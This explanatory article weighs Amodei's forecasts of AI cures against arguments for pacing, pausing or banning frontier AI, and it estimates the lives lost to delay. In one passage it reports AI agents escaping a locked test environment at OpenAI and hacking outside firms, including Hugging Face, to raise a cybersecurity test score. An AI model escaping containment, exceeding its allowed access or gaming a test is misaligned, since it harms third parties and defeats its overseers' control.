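# What the size of promised AI benefits implies for the pace of development

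## What is promised, and why does it matter for the pace of AI?

The leaders of several AI companies predict that their technology will cure most diseases, speed up economic growth and lift billions of people out of poverty. Some of them also warn that it could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Together, these predictions raise the question of how fast companies should build more capable AI and how fast governments should let them. Writers who start from much the same forecast disagree about the answer. Some argue that developers should hurry because every year without the cures means more deaths. Others argue that benefits so large and lasting are worth waiting some years for, if the delay makes us more likely to get them at all.

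### The forecast

The best-known version is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic and a biophysicist by training. Amodei asks what would happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, can direct laboratory equipment through a computer, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could exist as early as 2026, or take much longer.

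Amodei's argument borrows an idea from economics. Extra intelligence speeds up a field only where intelligence is the scarce input, just as extra pilots add little to an air force that is short of planes. He thinks intelligence is often the scarce input in biology. He estimates that more than half of all progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as gene editing or genome sequencing. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune mechanism behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see what they could do with it. He infers that abundant AI talent could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold, and so fit 50 to 100 years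 of biological progress into five to ten.

He stops short of predicting a hundredfold speedup because cells and animals develop at their own speed and many experiments must be done in sequence. He is less worried about clinical trials. He argues that most are slow because the drugs barely work and only huge studies can detect the effect. For drugs that work well, he allows about a year from start to finish.

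From this rate he derives a list:

- prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease
- a fall of 95% or more in both cancer deaths and new cases
- prevention of Alzheimer's disease, and cures for most genetic and mental illness
- a human lifespan of about 150 years

Some of these promises are better supported than others. For cancer, Amodei points to death rates that have fallen about 2% a year for decades. For lifespan, he notes that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, and extends the trend to a compressed twenty-first century that would double it again. But he grants that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, many of them in childhood, whereas the next would require slowing ageing. His other evidence is that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, which is far from doubling it in people.

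He says he is less sure about poverty, because intelligence cannot solve corruption, weak institutions and distrust of new treatments as readily as it solves laboratory problems. He guesses that perhaps half of the health gains could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is growth of 20% a year, twice what the fastest East Asian economies sustained in the late twentieth century. Half would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa, with about $2,000 of output per person, to China's present level in five to ten years. At 20% a year, ignoring population growth, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's figure is roughly $13,000, so reaching it would take about ten years even in this scenario.

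Amodei's forecasts describe a world "if everything goes right", and he calls them guesses. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes the earlier essay as a picture of a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks. The forecasts therefore estimate how large the benefits would be if that succeeds, but don't estimate how likely success is. Anyone who treats the cures as the expected result of building AI quickly has added their own unstated estimate of that likelihood.

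Later versions of the promise keep the condition but set earlier dates. In a video for Anthropic's investors in November 2026, which Financial Express reported under the title *'Cancer, Alzheimer's will be relics of the past'*, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be gone in "less than a decade", now counting from the present, provided that "we do this right". He was addressing investors when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which is a reason to treat the shorter date with some caution. Amodei himself had written in 2024 that AI companies risk sounding like propagandists when they dwell on the benefits.

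### One patient, two dates for surgery

A small medical example shows why the same promise can support haste and delay. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds a formal model on a comparison of this kind; the figures here are invented.)

A patient has a serious illness, and a surgeon can operate today. One patient in ten dies during the operation. In a year, a better technique will cut that to one in twenty, but the illness kills 3% of such patients each year. A successful operation gives 20 healthy years.

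We can compare the options by their *expected value*, which is the sum of the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Operating today has an expected value of 0.90 × 20 = 18 years. A patient who waits must survive both the year and the operation, so waiting has an expected value of 0.97 × 0.95 × 20 = 18.4 years, slightly more than operating today. The table repeats the calculation for an operation that gives 40 years, and for an illness that kills 8% of patients a year.

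| Yearly risk from the illness | Healthy years if surgery succeeds | Expected years, operating now | Expected years, waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 20 | 18.0 | 18.4 |
| 3% | 40 | 36.0 | 36.9 |
| 8% | 20 | 18.0 | 17.5 |
| 8% | 40 | 36.0 | 35.0 |

Doubling the benefit of the surgery doubles what the patient loses by dying during the wait and by dying during surgery, so the better date doesn't change. That date depends on how deadly the illness is compared with how much the surgery improves. With these numbers, the two dates are equally good when the illness kills about 5.3% of patients a year.

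The size of the benefit matters much more when the alternative is never operating than when it is operating later. Someone who could expect ten tolerable years without surgery should not accept a 10% risk of death to get eleven, but probably should to get forty. So a very large promised benefit is a strong argument against giving up AI for good, but a much weaker argument about when to build it. This result depends on the simplifying assumptions that every extra year of life counts the same and that the year of waiting counts for nothing.

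In the debate about AI, the *cost of delay* is the benefit that people lose because a technology arrives later than it could have, measured in lives, life-years or income. For the first patient, it is 0.57 of a year (3% of the 19 years that the safer operation offers on average), compared with a full year gained from the better technique. *Background risk* is the yearly chance of death or catastrophe until the technology arrives. The patient's comes from the illness, while humanity's comes from disease and ageing, as well as dangers such as war and pandemics that AI might help to reduce.

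*Transition risk* is the one-off chance that launching superintelligence ends in catastrophe. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The worst case is an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have achieved. The term "transition risk" comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Bostrom had earlier written of "step risk", according to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*.

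*Discounting* means counting a benefit for less the later it arrives, by a fixed percentage a year called the discount rate. At 3%, a benefit ten years away counts for about 74% of its full value, and one a century away for about 5%. This rate is enough to reverse the first patient's choice. Waiting delays all the healthy years by one year, so its 18.4 falls to 17.9, and operating today becomes the better option. Much of the disagreement over AI's timing depends on percentages this small.

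The comparison to a single patient fails in an important way, because the people who die during a delay are different from those who later enjoy the safer technology, many of whom do not exist yet. On a *person-affecting view*, a choice is good or bad through its effects on particular people, here those alive now. Someone who dies a year before the cure arrives misses it completely, and benefits to people born later do not make up for that. On an *impersonal view*, future lives count too, including those that will exist only if we choose one way. Extinction then destroys vastly more than the lives of the present population, while a year's delay removes a small part of a possibly very long future. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view in his paper. Someone who takes the impersonal view could agree with him on every probability and still disagree about timing.

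The patient's case also differs from AI because surgeons spend the year making the operation safer, and nothing guarantees that AI developers would use a delay equally well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on how carefully companies train, inspect and restrain their models, and he objects to any picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. If he is right, it makes little sense to ask how long to wait without asking what people will do in the meantime.

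### What "slowing AI" can mean

Unlike an operation, which a patient either has or does not have, AI arrives in parts, and people who propose to slow it want to slow quite different parts. Much confusion about the losses from delay comes from attributing to one proposal the losses that would follow from another.

A *ban* forbids building some kind of system, either permanently or until someone proves it safe. A ban on superintelligence would postpone the benefits that only superintelligence can deliver. If Amodei's argument holds, a ban that also covered the "powerful AI" he describes would postpone most of the cures on his list, because they depend on a tenfold rise in the rate of discovery that only such a system could bring about. The ban would still allow people to use existing models and narrower scientific tools.

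A *pause* is a halt in training or deploying more capable models, for a fixed or indefinite period. A 2023 open letter called for one. The loss from a pause depends on its length and what it covers. A halt in training postpones the next generation of models and everything that would have come from them, but a doctor or chemist who uses today's models loses nothing immediately.

*Pacing*, as Amodei (2026) uses the word in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, means slowing the rate at which capabilities improve, without stopping training, so that safety work keeps up. The amount of slowing can vary widely. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities before using it for research to make future AI more capable. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared this to a driver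 near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 85, when the only safe course is to stop. By contrast, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026).

Even that long slowdown would not hold back all of AI's benefits. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an *80,000 Hours* podcast interview about the plan, describe economic growth that still roughly doubles every year and a mid-2030s America with only 8% of people in paid work. These are projections from a scenario, and nobody can check them yet, but they show that the plan's supporters expect very large benefits and very large disruption well short of superintelligence. On their assumptions, waiting until 2040 would delay only part of what AI promises.

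*Holding back deployment* lets developers build a model but restricts who may use it, or when. Bostrom favours a version of this in many of the cases he models, with developers moving quickly to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Customers and patients lose out while they wait for access. The developer can keep studying the model and, unless a rule forbids it, use it to build the next one. Restricting release can therefore delay public benefits while doing little to slow the advance in capabilities.

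*Regulating uses* affects the benefits more directly, through rules for AI in hospitals, banks or courts, or through older rules that AI's products must pass. Amodei's essay gives an example from before the current AI boom: regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, which was unusually fast, but he thinks about two would have been enough. If so, protection was delayed by about seven months even though the science was finished, and faster progress in AI would not have shortened that delay.

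Slow adoption has a similar effect even without a rule. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* models poor countries that adopt transformative AI some years after rich ones. Once the leading economies accelerate, a fixed lag in years becomes a widening gap in income, because those economies grow more during each year of the lag. A country that adopts AI late therefore loses income no matter how early AI is built elsewhere.

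In 2026, Amodei, who still promises the cures, asked AI developers to slow down. Financial Express reported in *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed "we need to pace the frontier". According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the proposal, and President Trump rejected it.

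## Who argues from the promised benefits to speed, and who to caution?

Most people on both sides of the dispute over Amodei's proposal accept that the promised benefits are possible. They disagree about how dangerous AI is, what a delay would achieve, and who else would build it in the meantime.

### The case for speed

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the best-known argument for building AI as fast as possible. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives". He called a death "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented it but someone stopped that AI from existing. Fortune (2023) and the technology site 404 Media highlighted the passage when the manifesto appeared.

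Andreessen makes a factual claim and a moral one. The factual claim is that if AI will cure fatal diseases, more people will die of them the later the cure comes. The moral claim is that whoever causes the delay is responsible for those deaths in much the way a killer is. Someone can accept the factual claim and reject the moral one. For example, a regulator who delays a drug ought to count the patients who die waiting for it, even though the delay does not make the regulator a murderer.

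Governments may easily forget to count the benefits lost by slowing AI. An opinion column in the Colombian newspaper El Espectador, *La paradoja de frenar la IA* ("The paradox of slowing AI"), argues that this is because harm from AI makes headlines, but nobody counts a medicine discovered three years late as a harm of regulation. The columnist's example is Anthropic's new partnership with the drug company Novo Nordisk, which will use Anthropic's model Claude to develop medicines.

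Andreessen counts the deaths AI could prevent but not those it might cause. If it does pose that risk, faster development could kill people too, and by his standard the builders of a lethal system would also be murderers. His conclusion holds only if the chance of such deaths is small. He also writes of AI that was "prevented from existing", which describes a permanent ban. A slowdown would lead to far fewer deaths than a ban, though perhaps still a very large number.

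Andreessen's firm was still promoting the manifesto on 1 January 2026, when it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a conversation in which he answers questions about it. But other prominent opponents of a slowdown gave different reasons in 2026. The technology investor David Sacks warned that safety rules could become a barrier to entry, according to El Espectador. The largest AI companies can pay for audits, lawyers and outside evaluators that a new company can't afford, so rules meant to control the largest companies could protect them from competition. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said there was a "0% chance" that the world would end in 2030. He wanted courts to apply existing liability laws before governments wrote new ones, according to TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’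 fears* (2026). Neither man's argument depends on AI producing the promised cures.

Andreessen invests in technology companies and Huang sells them chips, so both profit from rapid development. Their financial interest is a reason to check their forecasts carefully, but it doesn't affect whether patients would die during a delay.

### Developers who want to slow down

Amodei opens his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with the same promise of cures. He adds that his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it, and that he himself survived an early-stage cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago.

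For years, Amodei argued for what he calls a "middle way". He reasoned that if Anthropic refused to build AI, people would lose the benefits or authoritarian states would control the technology, but that building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic would therefore build it carefully and make money doing so, hoping that competitors would copy its precautions. Earlier in 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still thought it untenable to stop AI or even slow it substantially, because authoritarian countries would carry on. He then turned to the slowness of governments in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

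By September, two developments had changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second came in July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how AI agents escaped from a locked test environment at OpenAI and hacked at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, equally out of control, could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

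He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic has committed to this regardless of what others do.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help, since some agreements of this kind could break competition law.
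3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. According to an opinion piece, The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, the possible agreements range from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Amodei is still as hopeful about the cures, but he now sees more danger and more use for extra time. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, but that a year or two now could let researchers greatly reduce the risk. He adds that progress "will still seem fast". Andreessen's argument applies to this delay. If the cures depend on more powerful AI, delaying it by a year or two would postpone many of them by about as long, and some people in the position of Amodei's father would die in between. Supporters of pacing then need to argue that a better chance of developing powerful AI safely is worth those deaths.

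Altman had been moving the same way. After the Hugging Face attack, he said OpenAI had paused its own training and that "we may have to pace" development so society could prepare, according to Axios. In September he endorsed Amodei's proposal and promised evaluators the same access. Hassabis and Musk also backed the proposal, and Musk had already supported the 2023 call for a six-month halt. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft wanted "deliberate pacing" but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of companies.

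Their companies did not visibly slow down. Two days after endorsing the essay, Musk announced four more versions of his model Grok, while Altman announced a major launch for that week and six more for a developer conference. El Espectador doesn't conclude from this that they were lying, since each company may want a slower race but be unwilling to slow down first.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta denied that companies need to act together. He said competition and legal liability already give each of them enough reason to train its models safely. Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without asking its rivals to do the same.

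OpenAI's behaviour partly supports him. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, credits the company with pausing its largest training run for a few weeks after its model Astra proved extremely good at hacking. But she adds that the researchers who tested Astra told OpenAI they could not tell whether it was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. A rule OpenAI adopted in 2025 also allows it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. So companies sometimes accept short delays on their own, but there is much less evidence that one would accept a long delay while its rivals continued.

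### The employees' letter

In late July 2026, before Amodei's essay, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable general models) published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which made a more limited request. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the statement on his blog, thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

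The signatories write that AI could help to create "a dramatically better future", but that companies may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They argue that society may need the option to buy time to "realize AI's potential". Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together, so the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

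Andreessen argues that the promised benefits are a reason not to delay AI development. The signatories cite the same benefits as a reason to be able to slow it down, because a catastrophe would destroy those benefits too. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet but, as The Decoder explained, want the ability to do so if it becomes necessary.

This limited request allowed people with very different views to sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. His colleague Leo Gao thought that humanity needed one to survive. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, told his accelerationist followers that he stood with them "on the side of eliminating death and disease" and would fight any permanent pause. The signatures therefore show support for preparing to slow down, but we can't infer from them how many of these employees want to slow down now.

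The signatories are also a small share of the workforce. According to a count that thezvi reproduced, 546 people signed at Anthropic (about 10% of its staff), 350 at OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 at Google, including DeepMind (about 2%). The percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, so it was not a revolt against management.

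Writing for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist and Khan examine the letter in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. They treat lost benefits, including new cures and abundant robotic labour, as a serious drawback of slowing AI. They still want the government to prepare, starting with measures that would do little harm if the risks proved exaggerated. They think good preparation might also allow AI to advance faster and spread more widely than it does today. If they are right, some safety work would bring the benefits sooner, which would give people who want speed their own reason to support it.

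### Researchers who want a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. Soares thought the employees' letter too mild and particularly disliked the phrase about realising AI's potential. He replied that AI also has the potential to wipe us out, which is much easier to realise than its potential to, for example, cure ageing.

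According to Soares, experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He argued that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately, and nobody would start by praising the better commutes it might bring.

His comparison makes the risk vivid but leaves out most of the harm of closing the bridge. Commuters can usually take another road, but someone with an incurable disease has no other treatment. A fairer version would make the bridge the only route to a hospital, so that closing it would kill some patients. If the chance of collapse were 90%, the authorities would still close it, because hardly anyone would get across. At 2%, their decision would depend on how many patients the closure would kill and how long the repairs would take.

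Bostrom says that Yudkowsky and Soares both favour building superintelligence eventually. If so, they want to postpone the benefits, perhaps for a long time, and their disagreement with Amodei is about when to build and under what conditions. Soares's comments on the letter only weakly support this reading. He grants that AI could cure ageing, but suggests that society should address the danger of self-replicating, self-improving machines "by just not going there".

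A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, was clearer about when a ban should end. Its supporters want to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published the text in its newsletter and reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Neither condition has a deadline, so the ban might last a few years if safety research went well. If the public never agreed, the ban would be permanent, and so would the loss of any benefits that only superintelligence could provide.

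David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that the world needs an "immediate, indefinite, international moratorium" on frontier AI development. The moratorium would begin well before superintelligence, so it would also postpone benefits that less powerful future systems could bring.

### Governments and companies that reject pacing

President Trump called the warnings of catastrophe "a hoax". Citing competition with China, he said that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing into regulation would mean losing the race. Vice President JD Vance's position was closer to Zuckerberg's. He argued that companies that fear their own products can already stop making them.

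Trump's argument also begins with an enormous prize, but a different one from Amodei's. A cure for cancer could help patients everywhere, no matter which country's AI discovered it, but only one side can have military and economic dominance. The more a country expects to gain from finishing first, the harder it is to persuade it to slow down. The New Indian Express describes a model of this problem by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, two competitors choose whether to race or pause, and the larger the winner's advantage, the fewer the situations in which an agreement to pause makes sense. The model also includes the harm from losing control of AI, which the researchers allow to be greater than the value of winning. In that case, even a government that cares only about its own country could have reason to hold back.

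The reaction from China was also hostile. According to Alberto, President Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", though Alberto does not say where Xi made the remark. He also quotes the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, which accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". A newspaper article is weaker evidence than a government statement, but the complaint has some basis because Amodei wants to slow progress while also widening the American lead through controls on chip exports. Trump has the opposite fear, that a slowdown would let China win.

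On 28 September, TIME magazine published *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (Kumar, 2026), by Ravi Kumar S, chief executive of the IT services company Cognizant. Cognizant's *AI Builder Brief* (2026) names his colleagues Babak Hodjat and Jeff DeMarrais as co-authors and includes Kumar's summary that slowing the frontier "won't make us safer". The three expect the future of AI to lie in networks of specialised agents, not in one all-powerful system. They argue that companies should give each agent a clear role and limits, and build in controls before using it more widely. On this view, businesses can gain the benefits while managing the risks.

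This is sensible advice for a bank or hospital that uses AI, but it helps less against the danger that worries Amodei. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's own testing, where a customer's controls could not have stopped them.

Cognizant makes money by helping other companies use AI. In October, Kumar told investors that this and related work were a "multibillion-dollar opportunity" (Gandharv, 2026, *Cognizant Q3 Earnings*). The company also sells services built on Claude, whose developer asked for the slowdown. In November it announced a group of more than 25,000 people for that work (EconoTimes, *Cognizant Forms Claude Frontier Capability Group of More Than 25,000*). Pacing would not obviously hurt this business. Better models might bring in more work, but slower progress would give clients more time to adopt the models they already have.

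Anthropic's interests are equally mixed. The New Indian Express puts the expected value of Anthropic's coming share listing above two trillion dollars. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The newspaper's columnist replied by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. National Review, a conservative magazine, likewise suspected that Amodei and Altman would benefit if the government protected their position. But Anthropic and OpenAI would also lose sales if they delayed better models. Even the nonprofits that campaign for a ban need donors who share their alarm. These interests are good reasons to ask each side for evidence, but they don't show how dangerous AI is or how many people a delay would kill.

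### Where the premises differ

The participants disagree most about the chance of catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade above 10%, according to The Week. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Huang's 0% covers only 2030. These are all personal judgements, and there is no record of past superintelligences to test them against.

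People who agree on the size of the risk could still disagree about pace. Someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% but thinks extra time cannot reduce it has no safety reason to wait. Someone who expects a less careful country to build the same system a few months later has little reason to wait either. It also matters whether the loss of AI's benefits would be permanent. Humanity could still gain them after a slowdown but not after extinction, and patients who died waiting would never receive them.

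The table compares four positions on these premises. Where people have not stated a view, the entry gives the premise their conclusion seems to depend on.

| Premise | Accelerationists | Supporters of pacing | Supporters of a ban | Trump and his allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is catastrophe? | Unlikely enough that lives lost to delay matter more | Likely enough to justify slowing, or preparing to slow | Too likely to continue building | The fear is a "hoax" |
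| Does time reduce the risk? | Too little to justify the deaths | Yes, if companies use it for safety work | Yes, but it may take very long | There is little risk to reduce |
| Would others build it anyway? | The argument about lost lives does not depend on this | Yes, unless companies and governments coordinate | Not if governments enforce a worldwide ban | Yes, China would |
| Whose lives count? | Chiefly people who would die before the cures arrive | Patients today, and everyone a catastrophe would harm | Everyone, because everyone could die | Americans first |
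| Does a missed chance return? | Not for people who die waiting | Yes after a slowdown, perhaps not after a catastrophe | Yes after a ban that ends, never after extinction | No, because the winner keeps the lead |

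## How is the cost of a year's delay calculated?

Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths. To estimate how many, we need to know how many people die each year, what share of those deaths AI could postpone, and how much later it would do so if development slowed. The UN publishes good estimates of yearly deaths, but the other two numbers are guesses.

### From all deaths to the deaths AI could postpone

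Bostrom starts from 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. UN projections support this. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024) reproduces the UN's figure of 62.39 million deaths for 2024, or 170,463 a day, and the 2025 edition gives 63.14 million for 2025. Both editions use the UN's 2024 revision, which is still the latest. Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2026) lists the next update for July 2027.

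The number of deaths each year is rising by about 750,000, so on that trend roughly 71 million people would die in 2035. An estimate for treatments that arrive in the 2030s should use the deaths projected for that decade, but the examples here use 62 million a year to keep the arithmetic simple.

AI could postpone only some of these deaths. It would have to find treatments that work, and the treatments would have to reach the people who need them. Nobody knows what share of deaths AI could postpone, so suppose it is eventually 10%, or 6.2 million deaths a year.

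The benefit would also take time to build up. Developing a drug takes roughly 10 to 15 years, according to *Must AI cure cancer?*, and hospitals then need time to adopt it. In the invented example below, AI's treatments reach full effect five years after first use. The table shows how many deaths they postpone each year if they arrive on time and if the whole process starts a year late.

| Year | Deaths postponed, on time (millions) | Deaths postponed, a year late (millions) | Difference (millions) |
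|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 0 |
| Total | 23.4 | 17.2 | 6.2 |

The differences add up to 6.2 million, exactly one year of the benefit at full effect, because once both versions have reached full effect, the late one has had the same build-up but one year less at that level. If the treatments took twenty years to spread instead of five, the loss would fall over more years but its total would not change.

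In general, if a delay moves the whole course of benefits back by *D* years and changes nothing else, then

deaths not postponed = *D* × *s* × *M*

where *M* is the number of deaths a year and *s* is the share of them that AI would postpone at full effect. With a one-year delay and a share of 10%, the result is 1 × 0.10 × 62 million = 6.2 million. Multiplying the delay by all deaths would give 62 million, ten times too many.

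The same formula works for a single medicine. The columnist in El Espectador worried about a medicine discovered three years late. If that medicine would postpone 100,000 deaths a year once everyone who needed it could get it, 300,000 people would die sooner because of the three-year delay.

The result depends heavily on the share:

| Share of deaths AI would postpone | Benefits six months late | One year late | Two years late |
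|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.31 million | 0.62 million | 1.24 million |
| 10% | 3.1 million | 6.2 million | 12.4 million |
| 50% | 15.5 million | 31 million | 62 million |

If the year or two that Amodei wants for safety work delayed AI's benefits by the same amount, between 620,000 and 62 million lives would be lost. Even the lowest figure is very large by the standards of ordinary policy, but someone weighing those deaths against a risk of catastrophe could easily support the delay if the figure were 620,000 and oppose it if it were 62 million.

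The formula also implies that if companies paused in 2027, the pause would mainly harm later patients, who would have received a treatment in time if it had come a year sooner. Most of the people who died in 2027 would have died anyway, because the treatments would not have been ready.

### Why a one-year pause may not cost a year of benefits

The *D* in the formula is the delay to the benefits, which can be shorter than the pause that causes it. Suppose a new model would design a drug in 2029, and a pause moves this to 2030. If no hospital has room to run the trial until 2031, patients get the drug on the same day with or without the pause. A commenter on *The costs of caution*, a forum post about what the world loses by slowing AI, thought that hundreds of millions of AI researchers would speed up medicine greatly but with diminishing returns, because medicine is often held up by things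 other than a shortage of researchers.

A pause could also delay the benefits by more than its own length, because investors might withdraw their money and research teams might break up, and both would take time to replace. A pause that stops only the training of new models would probably cause less of this disruption than one that closes laboratories.

The uncertainty matters even for very short delays. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for AI research. If that wait made every benefit two weeks late and the share of deaths prevented were 10%, about 240,000 more people would die. If progress were limited by clinical trials instead, the wait might cause no extra deaths.

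Slowing or pausing the training of frontier models would also leave existing models in use. Townhall's *If Whoever Wins AI Wins, Why Are We Preventing It From Reaching* (2026), an opinion column, warns that a slowdown could harm patients by delaying diagnoses and keeping useful tools from them. But it supports this with tools that doctors and scientists already have, including a model that recognises heart attacks the conventional criteria miss and Google's AlphaGenome, which predicts how changes in DNA affect gene activity. By June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,614 medical devices that use AI.

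The column also cites an estimate that wider use of AI could save $200–360 billion a year in healthcare. Hospitals could pursue much of that saving during a pause if it comes from wider use of existing models, not better ones. The columnist's stronger point is that alarm about frontier AI could make patients and hospitals distrust all medical AI. In that case, a slowdown would delay benefits even from medical AI that the pause doesn't restrict.

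The share *s* should therefore include only the deaths that later models would postpone and existing ones would not. If wider use of today's models could achieve four of the ten percentage points in the example, a one-year delay to their successors would result in 3.7 million lives lost instead of 6.2 million. The loss could be smaller still if companies moved computing power from training new models to medical research, as Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) urges.

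### Lives and life-years

A treatment only postpones death. If AI saves someone from cancer in 2040, that person may still die of heart disease in 2045 and be counted in that year's deaths. Yearly deaths could therefore fall when the treatments arrive and rise again later, even though the treatments still worked. For the same reason, "6.2 million lives" doesn't measure how much extra life people lose.

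The number of life-years lost to a year's delay depends on how much longer each person would have lived. The Inter Press Service, citing UN data, gives a life expectancy of 74 years at birth and 18 more years at age 65. If all 6.2 million people were newborns, the loss would be about 460 million life-years. If they were all 65, it would be about 112 million. If they were very frail and would have lived only one more year each, it would be 6.2 million.

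These averages assume that the people AI saves are otherwise as healthy as others their age, which many patients are not. But a treatment for ageing itself could add far more years than any of these figures. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could raise remaining life expectancy to about 1,400 years. On that assumption, the same 6.2 million people would lose more than 8 billion life-years by missing the treatment. Two people who agree on the number of deaths can therefore differ more than a thousandfold in their estimates of the loss if one expects AI to cure particular diseases and the other expects it to stop ageing.

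### The same calculation for poverty

A delay could also prolong harms other than death. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) bases his case for speed on what billions of people alive today would gain, including better medicine, prosperity and a greater variety of products. The most urgent of these gains is the promised end of extreme poverty.

The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) counts 811 million people, about one in ten, who live on less than $3.00 a day. Because someone can stay poor for decades, we measure the loss in person-years, each of which is one more year that one person spends in extreme poverty. If AI would eventually lift 10% of these people out of extreme poverty, a delay that pushed this back by a year would add 81 million person-years of extreme poverty. The figure would be 8 million if AI lifted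 1% of them out, and about 406 million if it lifted 50%.

The starting figure is itself uncertain. The UN's *No poverty* gives 826 million for the same year. That difference of 15 million is nearly twice the whole loss at a share of 1%. In its March update, the World Bank (2026) raised its estimate for one region by 21 million people, mainly because of a new survey from Pakistan.

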